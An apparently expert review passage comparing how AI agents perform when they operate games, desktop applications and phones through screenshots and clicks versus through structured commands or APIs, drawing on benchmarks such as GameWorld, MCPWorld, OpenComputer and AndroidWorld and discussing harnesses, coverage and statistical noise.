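GameWorld, the benchmark of browser games, has 170 tasks, five for each of its 34 games, which include *Tetris*, *Minesweeper*, *Pac-Man* and a copy of *Minecraft*. The agent acts through either mouse and keyboard events or semantic commands, and works from screenshots in both cases. It can take up to 100 actions per task, and the game pauses while the agent computes its next action.

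Each task sets a target, and the main score measures how far the agent got towards it. If b is the starting score, τ the target and q the best score the agent reached, then

progress = (q − b) / (τ − b)

with a maximum of 1. An agent that starts with no coins, needs 20 and collects 8 has made 40% progress. If it dies, the game restarts, and the agent keeps its best score and whatever remains of its 100 actions.

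Ouyang and colleagues tested 13 models, five of them with both sets of controls:

| Model | Progress with mouse and keyboard | Progress with semantic commands | Interface gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 39.3% | −1.0 |
| Seed-1.8 | 39.8% | 39.0% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.6% | 35.4% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 30.8% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 30.6% | +0.2 |

Three of the five models did slightly better with the mouse and keyboard, and the average gap was −0.2 points. The share of tasks the agents completed also barely changed. Claude completed 19.4% with the mouse and keyboard and 20.6% with semantic commands, while Seed-1.8 completed 20.0% with each. A student who had never seen the games made 64.1% progress with the same limit of 100 actions, at least 24 points more than any of these agents.

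To measure how much scores vary by chance, the researchers ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of the two open Qwen models and each set of controls. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 1.1 points, so two single runs of the smaller model could easily differ by 1.6 points even if the interface had no effect. Averaged over ten runs, the gaps were +0.2 points for the smaller model and +0.3 for the larger one, about what chance alone would produce. The researchers did not repeat the runs for the other three models, so it is unclear whether the −1.8 for Qwen3-VL-Plus reflects the interface or chance.

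The differences were larger within each type of game, but neither interface was consistently better. On puzzles, Claude made 43.8% progress with the mouse and keyboard and 51.5% with semantic commands, while Seed-1.8 fell from 52.0% to 48.7%. On platform games, semantic commands raised the smaller open Qwen model's score by 4.6 points and lowered the larger one's by 5.7. With only 35 puzzle tasks and 40 platform tasks, much of this variation is probably noise.

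### Why semantic commands made so little difference

The two conditions were very similar. Both agents had to read the game from a screenshot, and each semantic command stood for a single low-level action. In *2048*, for instance, one agent pressed `ArrowLeft` and the other called `move_left`. The prompt told the first agent that `ArrowLeft` slides all tiles left, so neither had to work out the controls.

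Only *Minesweeper* and the *Minecraft* copy require an agent to aim with the mouse during play. In *Minesweeper*, an agent with a mouse has to click on the right square, while an agent with semantic commands can name it:

```
reveal_cell(cell="c4")
```

This command removes the need for grounding, but the two games supply only 10 of the 170 tasks. Even if semantic commands raised progress by 30 points in both games, the overall average would rise by only 1.8 points, so the small gap is weak evidence about how well these models click.

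Semantic commands don't help with timing either. In *Flappy Bird*, the player steers a bird between pipes by choosing when to flap, and consecutive screenshots look almost identical. Calling `flap` instead of pressing the space bar doesn't make that choice any easier. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the games into five levels by the main ability each requires. With both sets of controls, agents did badly at the level meant to be simplest, which requires well-timed actions such as dropping a block onto a tower. They did much better at puzzles such as *2048* and *Wordle*.

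Semantic commands also had drawbacks. Qwen3-VL-30B gave an unusable reply 2.7% of the time with them, usually because it failed to call any command, and less than 0.1% of the time with the mouse and keyboard. Claude's prompts were also longer with semantic commands, and a full run cost $244, compared with $172 with the mouse and keyboard.

Semantic commands may be more useful when an agent can see a record of its past actions. With no record of earlier rounds, Qwen3-VL-235B made 30.0% progress with semantic commands and 30.3% with the mouse and keyboard. When the harness showed it the last two rounds, the figures were 30.6% and 28.7%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a list of past commands shows what the agent was trying to do, while a list of key presses mostly adds clutter. The 1.9-point gap is about twice the normal variation between runs of this model. If the difference is real, the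 harness can change the size of the gap between interfaces even when the games and commands stay the same.

### Four visual tasks through a screen or an API

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, ran a comparison on tasks from *embodied AI*, the study of agents that perceive and act in physical surroundings, often simulated ones. They built a separate program for each of four research competitions:

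- In VLNVerse, the agent moves through a 3D scene to a place described in words.
- In DialNav, it finds its destination by asking for directions from a guide, played by another model.
- In OpenSUN3D, it explores a 3D scan and selects the part a person would touch to do something, such as the handle that opens a drawer.
- In MeViSv2-Text, it marks the objects in a video that match a description of their movement.

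The agent used the GUI by looking at the program's screen and controlling a mouse and keyboard, and it used the API by calling the same operations as functions. Both conditions used the same model and task inputs.

| Task | Measure | GUI | API | Interface gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | Ended within three metres of the target | 85.2 | 83.9 | +1.3 |
| DialNav | Reached the destination | 63.4 | 67.4 | −4.0 |
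| OpenSUN3D | Precision of the selected regions | 28.1 | 26.7 | +1.4 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Combined accuracy score | 94.6 | 95.8 | −1.2 |

Each interface came out ahead on two tasks. The GUI agent was strong, winning the OpenSUN3D competition itself and placing second in MeViSv2-Text, third in DialNav and sixth in VLNVerse. Aggarwal and Welleck expect any sufficiently capable agent to do equally well through either interface, although one may be more efficient. They cite tests on ordinary desktop software in which the gap between the interfaces has also narrowed.

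The experiment is too small to establish this. It used a subset of each competition's validation tasks, and the paper gives neither the number of tasks nor any margin of error. If the DialNav figures came from 100 independent attempts with each interface, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7 points. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini Flash models, so the result may not hold for other model families.

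The screens were also unusually convenient. Aggarwal and Welleck designed them for these tasks, with numbered exits in DialNav and keyboard shortcuts for movement in VLNVerse. An agent using an old accounting program would have to work with the program's existing menus.

The nature of the tasks may also have kept the gaps small. An API can spare the agent from using the buttons around an image, but the agent still has to understand the image. To select a drawer handle, for example, it has to find the handle in the scene. If it calls a function that selects a point, it presumably still has to specify which point.

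### Changing what the agent sees

Replacing the picture itself can have a much larger effect. Paglieri and colleagues' BALROG, a 2024 benchmark of six classic games with separate language and vision tracks, gave an early sign of this. In a comparison of game benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues summarize its result as "Visual input degrades performance." BALROG tested models from 2024, which struggled with images much more than current ones do.

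*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested models from September 2024 to May 2025 and found that 40% of the runs from screenshots did no better than random play. It therefore adds two aids. For games on a grid, a *perception module* replaces the screenshot with text taken directly from the game's data, such as "Box at (2,3)". This module is an oracle component because it supplies information the agent would otherwise have to read from the screen. A *memory module* adds a record of recent moves and written lessons from past mistakes.

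The designers tested the aids separately in *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level impossible. The figures are average scores over three runs:

| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and memory | Text board | Text board and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
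| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini scored six times as much when it could read the positions of the boxes as text. It could evidently plan several pushes ahead, but its screenshot score didn't show this. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick scored zero in every condition, so seeing the board can't have been their only obstacle. All six models scored between 0 and 1.3 from screenshots, so those scores barely distinguished good planners from bad ones.

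In *2048*, memory helped the weaker models more than the text board did. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 44.6 to 98.1 with memory and to 73.7 with the text board. Even 98.1 is slightly below the 100.4 that random moves achieve. The lessons in the memory module came from o3, a stronger model, so some of the improvement may reflect o3's judgment. The handbook that a stronger model wrote for Claude Haiku in TextCraft has the same problem.

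Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TowerMind*, tested the opposite change by adding a screenshot to a full text description. Their game is a tower defence game, in which the player builds towers beside roads to stop waves of enemies. Each action consists of a type, such as upgrading a tower, and a position on the game's map. The available actions stayed the same in both conditions. The figures below are percentages of what human experts achieved:

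| Model | Score, text only | Score, text and screenshot | Valid actions, text only | Valid actions, text and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 42% | 86% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 41% | 85% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 30% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 21% | 26% | 70% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 21% | 7% | 32% | 35% |

The first four models scored higher with the screenshot, even though the text already listed the coordinates of everything visible. This supports the suspicion from the *RollerCoaster Tycoon* experiment that models can find a layout hard to use when it is given only as text. Llama 3.2, the oldest model in the table, scored much lower with the screenshot, as BALROG's result would suggest.

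In the last two columns, the same four models issued more invalid orders with the screenshot but defended their base better. Measuring only valid actions would have suggested that the screenshot hurt their performance.

*lmgame-Bench* and TowerMind don't contradict each other. In *Sokoban*, the picture was the agent's only source of facts about the board, and misreading one box could ruin the plan. In TowerMind, the agent had the exact facts as text and could use the picture to see how they related to each other. The models still made basic spatial mistakes. They repeatedly built towers too far from any road to hit an enemy, although the prompt contained enough information to rule those sites out.

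### Turning a plan into a movement

Even a structured action can take skill to execute if one of its arguments is hard to judge. In the *Super Mario* game of *lmgame-Bench*, an agent sends actions such as `(jump, 10)`, which makes Mario jump for ten frames. In *Lmgame Bench*, a set of slides about the benchmark, Hu, Huo and colleagues describe a model that understood that Mario needed momentum and height to clear a pipe but couldn't choose the right length of jump. They call this a knowing-doing gap. Missing information may be partly to blame. The model received only one image after each action, so if Mario was in mid-air, it couldn't tell how high he had already jumped.

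*ComboBench* (2025) more directly tests how well models turn a plan into movements, using 262 situations from four virtual-reality games. A model receives a goal such as "tame the horse" and has to list the headset and controller movements that would achieve it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models scored between 7.8 and 8.5 for breaking a goal into steps, close to the human score of 8.2, but between 0.5 and 4.5 for turning steps into device movements.

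Designers of structured tests worry about this pattern. If these models had played through the controllers, poor control would have hidden their ability to break down a task. But the models never played the games. The researchers compared their written steps with a sequence recorded by an experienced player, so a different sequence that would also have worked could score badly. People given the same input as the models matched the whole recorded sequence only 1.2% of the time, less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 5.8%. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the movements would have failed.

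The results are also old. The seven models range from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and screen control has improved a great deal since then. Aggarwal and Welleck note that two years ago, screen agents needed labels drawn over the screenshot or a separate model to find their targets. Now a single model chooses the action and writes the coordinates as ordinary text.

### When the game doesn't wait

All the GameWorld scores so far come from games that paused while the model was thinking. In the real-time version, GameWorld-RT, Ouyang and colleagues let the games run on:

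| Model | Controls | Seconds per step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Mouse and keyboard | 6.2 | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Semantic commands | 6.4 | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Mouse and keyboard | 2.4 | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Semantic commands | 3.4 | 32.9% |

The gap between interfaces stayed below one point for both models. The smaller model responded about twice as fast as the larger one but made no more progress.

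Both models scored higher in real time than in the paused games, but that doesn't mean real-time play is easier. An action usually lasts 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, so 100 actions cover less than a minute of a paused game. At 6.2 seconds per step, 100 actions cover more than ten minutes of a game that keeps running, which gives the models more time to make progress. Ouyang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two versions directly.

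*Beyond Scaling* offers a clearer test of the clock. Two models command armies on a map of hexagons, using structured actions such as moving a unit to a given hexagon or attacking a given enemy. One mode is turn-based with unlimited thinking time, and the other runs in real time. The ratings below are a version of Elo that gives extra credit for quick victories with few losses:

| Model | Turn-based rating | Real-time rating |
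|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1,206 | 843 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 835 | 915 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1,006 | 972 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 877 | 1,157 |

The thinking version of Kimi, which reasons at length before it answers, won every game in the turn-based mode. In real time, it won only 21% of its games and was 73 points behind the instruct version. The two Qwen models also swapped places between modes. A model's ratings in the two modes aren't directly comparable, because one mode had 14 models and the other had 18. The order within each pair can still be compared across modes, since both models in a pair faced the same set of opponents.

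None of these models had to click on anything in either mode. The game and the kind of structured actions were the same, but which Kimi model looked like the better strategist depended on whether the game ran in real time. *Beyond Scaling* attributes GLM-4.6's first place in real time partly to the fast servers that ran it, so the ranking also depends on hardware.

Image input can also affect an agent's speed, which matters in a game that keeps running while the agent chooses its next move. The paper compares four text models with versions that can process images. The text version of Qwen3-30B-Instruct made 492 moves per game and the vision version made 200. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 178 and 72. In all four pairs, misjudged distances and positions made up a smaller share of the vision model's errors, but in three pairs the vision model gave more invalid commands overall. The paired models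 were trained separately, so the images may not be the only cause of these differences.

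## Desktop and mobile tasks run through both kinds of interface

Switching between a screen and commands changed scores by at most four points in the browser games and visual tasks. With office programs, audio editors and phones, the differences are often much larger and can favor either interface. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 32 points lower with the screen in one study and 17 points higher in another. These differences depend largely on what the researchers let the agent do with its commands.

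### 440 desktop tasks with the same checks

*GUI vs. CLI*, from June 2026, has the most careful controls of these comparisons. The researchers started from the tasks in OpenComputer and kept applications for which CLI-Anything, an open-source project, already offered text commands. They ended up with 440 tasks in 18 applications, including the sound editor Audacity, the design program FreeCAD, LibreOffice and Chrome.

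For each task, both kinds of agent got the same instruction and starting files, and the same program checked the final state. The original instructions had told the agent which menus to open, so the researchers rewrote them to describe only the result. They also removed tasks that made sense in only one interface.

Each agent had to stay within its own interface. A screen agent could click, type and scroll, but it couldn't open a terminal, even by clicking on one. A command-line agent could use the shell to look up commands and inspect files, but it had to make every change through a command for the application. If no suitable command existed, it had to declare the task infeasible. These rules were in the prompt, so the comparison depends on the agents having followed them.

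| Model | Tasks passed with the screen | Tasks passed with commands | Interface gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | +34.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | +31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | +23.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | unknown |

The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. This gap understates the difference for any one model, because the command-line agent used GPT-5.5, a stronger model that the researchers didn't test with the screen. The three models that used both interfaces did 24 to 35 points better with the screen. That difference can't be attributed to the interface alone, because the command-line agents also ran in different harnesses, Codex and Claude Code.

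GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same commands. On word-processing tasks, it passed 64%, compared with 5% for GPT-5.4. An awkward set of commands evidently hurts some models much more than others.

Results with commands also varied more across the 12 types of work. GPT-5.5 with commands passed between 10% and 100% of tasks, depending on the type, while GPT-5.4 with the screen passed between 43% and 88%. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system, with named pages, labelled boxes and connecting lines. Every command-line agent succeeded, because the commands could add pages, boxes and connections directly. Every screen agent failed, and in the runs the researchers describe, the agent ran out of steps with only part of the diagram drawn. Another task was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. Every screen agent did this through the ordinary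 menus, but every command-line agent failed because the commands couldn't reliably write labels into the project file.

### Why the agents failed

The researchers read 80 failed runs from the best agent in each interface and gave each run one main cause. With commands, they attributed 75 of the 80 failures to a command that was missing or didn't work as documented. In one of these runs, the agent had to rename four shapes in a FreeCAD file. The FreeCAD command tried to read the file in the wrong format and crashed, and the agent declared the task infeasible, so the failure is almost no evidence about the agent's judgment.

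When the agent used the screen, 49 of the 80 failures came from carrying out a procedure badly, such as by doing steps in the wrong order or stopping before the last confirmation. In the other 31, the agent couldn't find the right control. The researchers warn that these two causes often overlap, since an agent may miss a menu because it doesn't know the procedure.

To test whether agents fail because they don't know the procedure, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the menu paths, the order of the steps and the dialogs to confirm for 176 tasks. The pass rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one extra task. The average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, so the agent took fewer detours but rarely succeeded where it had failed before. This matches the Office experiment, in which a map of the menus didn't help GPT-5 either. Not knowing the procedure is a small part of the difficulty for these models,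 which have more trouble following it accurately through many screens.

Some command-line failures raise doubts about the checks. One task asked the agent to add a sphere to a FreeCAD document, set its radius and change its label to "Planet". FreeCAD gives every object both an internal name and a label, and a sphere added through the menus automatically gets the internal name "Sphere". The command-line agent created an object with the internal name "Planet". It failed because the check looked for the internal name "Sphere", although the instruction did not mention internal names.

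Checks of this sort are usually sound for screen agents. *OpenComputer* found that its checks agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 runs. But a check that expects the screen's default values can penalise a command-line agent for a reasonable choice. Using the same check for both agents therefore makes a comparison fairer but does not guarantee that it is neutral.

### Repairing the commands

*Action coverage* is the share of a task's necessary operations that a structured interface exposes. To estimate it, the researchers went through every check in the benchmark and asked whether the existing commands could reliably produce the result that the check looked for. The answer was yes for only 37.6% of them. (GPT-5.5 could still pass 48.2% of the tasks because some checks matter to more tasks than others, and a command that works only in some situations may be enough for a particular task.)

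They then had GPT-5.5, running in Codex, repair the commands in four stages:

1. For each check, it read the code to find what the check inspected and which command, if any, could produce it.
2. It added or fixed commands wherever coverage was partial or missing, and tested them against the real checks.
3. It wrote a report on coverage for each application.
4. It updated the documentation so that agents would know what the new commands could do.

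People inspected and approved each stage. Coverage rose to 100%, and GPT-5.5's pass rate with the commands rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The average task time fell from 188 seconds to 163.

The 69.3% is an upper bound on what repairs of this kind would achieve in practice, because the model making the repairs could read the code that would later mark the tasks, and it kept working until the commands could satisfy every check. Anyone writing commands for real users has to guess what they will want to do. The researchers therefore treat the result as a diagnosis of the original score and not as a fair score for command-line agents. They have no evidence that the repaired commands would serve tasks outside the benchmark. The figure is not a limit on structured actions in general, since a stronger model might score higher with the same commands.

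The repair also tests the failure analysis. If missing or faulty commands had been the only obstacle in 94% of the failures, repairing them all should have raised the pass rate to about 97%, but it removed only about 41% of the failures. Many runs must have had another problem too, which a label like "missing command" can hide because it identifies the first thing that went wrong. For example, the agent might have misunderstood the task anyway or been unable to combine the new commands correctly.

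The gains were also uneven. The pass rate rose from 22% to 82% for the note-taking program Obsidian and the reference manager Zotero, and from 50% to 95% for Zoom. It didn't change for web tasks and fell slightly for spreadsheets and word processing. Even with full coverage, GPT-5.5 passed 35% of the web tasks, while GPT-5.4 had passed 88% of them using the screen.

### Letting the agent write its own commands

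OpenComputer's own comparison covers 343 tasks in 14 applications. It gives the command-line agent more freedom, letting it write bash commands and Python scripts as well as use the CLI-Anything commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 67.2% of the tasks this way and 73.0% with the screen, a gap of 5.8 points. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 3.5 points with this many tasks, so the screen's advantage is uncertain. GPT-5.4 passed 75.2% with the screen, but OpenComputer has no command-line result for it.

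The command-line agent was also more than four times as fast as the same model using the screen, which may matter more than a six-point difference in accuracy to someone with hundreds of files to process.

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of tools on 201 tasks in ten open-source desktop applications, including the code editor VS Code and the 3D program Blender. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the "GUI-only" condition it had the screen, mouse and keyboard but, despite the name, could also run bash commands. In the "MCP-only" condition it could call only the functions that each application offered through the Model Context Protocol. In the hybrid condition it had all of these tools.

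| Steps a person needs on the screen | Tasks | GUI-only (with bash) | MCP-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| All tasks | 201 | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

The agent scored 17 points higher with the screen and bash than with MCP functions alone, but this advantage disappeared on the longest tasks. That fits the earlier calculation, in which accumulating errors reduce success more for clicks than for function calls as tasks get longer. The evidence is weak, because the MCP-only agent led by only two tasks out of 45 on the long tasks. Each attempt was also limited to 300 seconds, and timeouts caused 19% of the GUI-only failures and none of the MCP-only ones, so some of the decline may reflect slowness rather than misclicks.

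Yan and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Of the MCP-only failures, 48% happened because the application offered no suitable function, and 47% because of poor reasoning. If the tasks in that 48% failed only because functions were missing, adding them would have raised the score to about 76%, roughly the same as the hybrid's. The repair of the 440-task commands suggests that the real gain would be smaller. Of the GUI-only failures, 73% came from poor reasoning, and less than 7% from imprecise clicks or controls that the agent couldn't find. Replacing clicks with these functions to prevent that last group of failures would therefore have caused many more failures from missing functions than it prevented.

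### Phone tasks

Android phones accept text commands through a developer tool called the Android Debug Bridge, which can read an app's database or change a setting without showing anything on the screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* used two existing sets of phone tasks, AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, to test coding agents that worked only through these commands.

The best command-line agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of the AndroidWorld tasks and 51.9% of the MobileWorld tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, the best of the three screen agents that the researchers ran themselves, completed 69.3% and 43.2%. The agents ran on different models, although the researchers describe the interface as the only variable. The three screen agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, two of them trained specifically for phones, while Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the strongest commercial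 models then available. The results show that commands can be a workable way to operate a phone, but they don't isolate the effect of the interface, because no model used both interfaces.

Coverage was far higher here than in the 440-task study because a general shell can do much more than a fixed list of commands. The researchers wrote working command-line solutions for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 101 of MobileWorld's 117. Most of the remaining tasks involved pictures or sound, such as copying figures from a photographed receipt, drawing freehand or recording audio. Claude Code's success rate was 80.9% on the AndroidWorld tasks that commands could solve.

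The researchers also wrote 45 new tasks, and on these the command-line agents were far ahead. They completed between 60.7% and 68.9%, and the screen agents between 22.2% and 33.3%. The tasks fall into five groups:

- changing many items at once, such as deleting every installer file in a folder
- finding items that meet several conditions
- calculating totals and rankings, such as the three largest categories of spending
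- combining information from several apps
- looking up system information that apps don't normally show

The researchers chose these groups because touchscreens handle them badly, and they made sure that every task had a working command-line solution. This selection nearly guarantees the result, so it can't show that commands are better in general, but it does show how large their advantage can be on suitable work. The advantage was largest for totals and rankings, where command-line agents succeeded about 80% of the time and screen agents 10% to 43%. On tasks that combined several apps, no screen agent succeeded more than 11% of the time.

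Older phone benchmarks have the opposite bias, which makes this choice of tasks less one-sided. Their designers started from what a person can do by tapping, so they left out tasks that people want done but that are tedious on a touchscreen. Three raters agreed closely on how realistic the 45 new tasks are, but a test made only of tasks that suit one interface will favour it even if every task is realistic.

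Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, kept the model the same. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 335 phone tasks, including those in AndroidWorld, with three sets of actions:

| Actions available | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 74.7% | 8.1 |
| Screen and command line | 77.0% | 7.8 |
| Screen and purpose-built functions | 79.2% | 6.5 |

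A language model wrote the purpose-built functions from human-written notes on how each app stores its data, and tested them on a simulated phone. To test a function that deletes a calendar entry, it created an entry with one function, checked that the entry existed with another, and then deleted it. Agents did slightly better with these functions than with an open command line. The improvement over the screen alone was 4.5 points, far less than the gap of at least 27 points between the two kinds of agent on the 45 tasks. Lee and colleagues always left the screen available, so their experiment measures what structured actions add to screen control, not how well they work alone.

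### Three generations of Claude

Computer-use models have improved quickly, so a gap measured in 2024 may not hold for current agents. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026; first released in February 2025) tested three successive versions of Claude on the same 300 programming tasks. The tasks, all done in VS Code, include completing a function, fixing a bug, reproducing a web page from a picture and changing the editor's settings. In one condition the agent had only the screen, mouse and keyboard. In the other it could also edit files and run bash commands directly.

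| Model | Released | Screen only | Screen, file editing and bash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 10.5% | 45.5% | −35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 17.7% | 49.4% | −31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 22.9% | 50.7% | −27.8 |

The gap narrowed over seven months because the screen-only score more than doubled, while the score with files and bash rose by only five points. The second condition kept the screen, so this isn't strictly a gap between interfaces. But Aggarwal and Welleck also ran Claude Sonnet 4 in a coding agent that used only text commands, and it scored 48.8%, so most of the benefit came from the commands.

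Some of the difference may come from the limit of 20 steps per task. An agent editing a file by mouse and keyboard uses up steps opening it, finding the right line and placing the cursor, whereas a single command can replace a piece of text.

The size of the difference also depended on the task. On simple function-writing exercises, the agent scored 100% with file commands and 25% with the screen alone, so the difficulty of the programming can't explain the low score. On tasks about the editor itself, such as installing an extension or renaming a variable throughout a project, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% with the screen alone and 38.3% with the extra commands. When the task was to configure the editor, the agent used only the screen, even though it had the extra commands.

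Unlike GPT-5.4 in the 440-task study, Claude gained a lot from being told how to do some of these tasks. On tasks that involved reorganising code, it succeeded 25% of the time by default and 75% when the prompt told it to use the editor's own rename and move features. An older model may know less about the software's features, and a low score with the screen would then partly reflect that.

Aggarwal and Welleck also built functions by hand for features that the editor already offered, such as a live preview of a web page. On the task of reproducing a web page from a picture, agents scored 23.5% with the screen alone, 48.1% with files and bash, and 79.5% with the hand-built functions. In principle, an agent could have used clicks to do everything these functions did. The two scores from agents with structured actions differ by 31.4 percentage points, while the scores for the screen alone and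 for files and bash differ by 24.6.

### Why the studies disagree

Two models have results for both interfaces in more than one of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the studies' gaps without changing the model:

| Model | Study | Screen | Commands | Interface gap | Who could use a general shell to make changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *Programming with Pixels* | 17.7% | 49.4% | −31.7 | the agent with commands |
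| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *MCPWorld* | 70.7% | 53.2% | +17.4 | the screen agent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *OpenComputer* | 73.0% | 67.2% | +5.8 | the agent with commands |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *GUI vs. CLI* | 49.1% | 25.2% | +23.9 | neither |

The gap between the two interfaces for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs by 49 points between two studies. The agent that could run bash commands did better in both, but bash was part of the structured interface in one study and the screen interface in the other. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, both studies used CLI-Anything commands and ran the command-line agent in Claude Code. The gap was 18 points smaller where the agent could also write its own scripts. A general shell has high coverage because an agent can write the operation it needs. With a fixed list of commands, coverage depends on which operations the list's author included.

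The tasks also differed, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. *Programming with Pixels* consists mostly of work on text files, which suits commands, while MCPWorld covers ordinary use of desktop applications. OpenComputer left 19 of its 33 applications out of the comparison because their tasks didn't suit a command line, which removed many cases where screen control would probably have done better. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that even in OSWorld, a widely used test of computer use meant for screen agents, about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal.

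The harness can matter as much as the choice of interface. On AndroidWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed between 58.9% and 69.5% of the tasks with bash, depending on which of three coding harnesses ran it. That spread of about 11 points is much larger than the 2.5 points between the best command-line agent and the best screen agent that the researchers ran. When they added four simple functions for querying databases and for finding, reading and writing files, GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 48.9% to 63.2% in one harness, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 71.8%. Part of the reason was that GPT-5.3 Codex often misplaced quotation marks in its bash commands, an execution failure much like a misclick, and the functions handled quotation marks automatically.

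Screen agents' scores depend just as much on the harness. *StateAct* (2026) describes a harness that has the model check a program's internal state before looking at the pixels. It raised a 31-billion-parameter model's score from 68.1% to 84.1% on AndroidWorld and from 48.7% to 68.4% on MobileWorld. Those gains are several times larger than the gain Lee and colleagues got from adding purpose-built functions to screen control.

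The model's age is the hardest factor to isolate. Results from the three versions of Claude suggest that the screen's disadvantage in programming shrank by about a point a month up to May 2025, but a trend on one set of tasks can't be extended to others. Agents can also quickly get better at using commands. GPT-5.5 doubled GPT-5.4's score with the same incomplete set of commands, but there is no screen result for GPT-5.5, so we can't tell whether the gap between the interfaces narrowed or both scores rose together.

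## Whether scores from structured interfaces overstate what agents can do in use

In the 440-task study, GPT-5.4's score with commands would have been far too pessimistic a forecast for anyone planning to use it through the screen. People usually worry about the opposite error. An agent might run a simulated company well through function calls, then fail in a real company because it can't operate the accounting program. For a structured test to overstate an agent's usefulness in this way, four things have to be true:

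1. The place where people use the agent offers only a screen.
2. The agent is weak at the skills that the test removed.
3. Those weaknesses affect the outcome.
4. Readers take the score as a forecast.

A simple formula shows how the first two interact. Suppose an agent completes a share s of its tasks with structured actions and a share g with the screen. Suppose also that the workplace has suitable functions for a share c of the tasks, that the agent uses them whenever it can, and that those tasks are no easier than the rest. Its success rate in use is then

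U = c × s + (1 − c) × g

and the structured score overstates it by

s − U = (1 − c) × (s − g)

For example, an agent might score 80% with structured actions and 60% with the screen. In a workplace where functions cover 70% of the tasks and the agent uses the screen for the rest, it would succeed 74% of the time, so the structured test would overstate its success by 6 points. The test would be accurate if functions covered every task, or if the agent did equally well with the screen. If the agent did better with the screen, the test would understate its success.

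### How much software has functions an agent can call

Peng (2026), in *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*, estimated how much of 30 widely used programs an agent could operate without a screen. The programs include GitHub, Slack, Shopify, Notion and Blender. Peng used a language model to list what each program lets a person do and checked the lists by hand, which gave 1,299 features. A feature is something a user wants for its own sake, such as exporting a video, rather than a single step like pressing the export button. For each feature, Peng then looked for an official function or command that does the same thing.

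Official functions fully covered 71.5% of the features. Another 16.5% had partial coverage, often because a function could read information but not change it, and 12.0% had none. Coverage varied widely between programs. Blender's Python interface covers nearly everything, while the video editor CapCut offers almost no functions. Notion has functions for its databases but not for comments or permissions. Everyday operations, such as creating a record, are more often covered than analysis and settings.

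The 71.5% figure is probably too high for many workplaces. Peng chose only programs with public developer documentation, which excludes old in-house systems with no callable functions. A single task may also need several features. If a task needed five, and each had an independent 71.5% chance of being callable, an agent could do about 19% of such tasks without a screen. The real share is likely to be higher than 19%, because a program with one callable feature usually has many.

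Peng also gave Claude Opus 4.8 tasks in ten open-source programs that it could operate only through official functions. It completed 56 of the 58 tasks that had a suitable function and none of the 19 that didn't. The latter result was almost certain in advance, because the instructions told the agent to report that it couldn't do a task if no documented function fitted.

### Agents that use both

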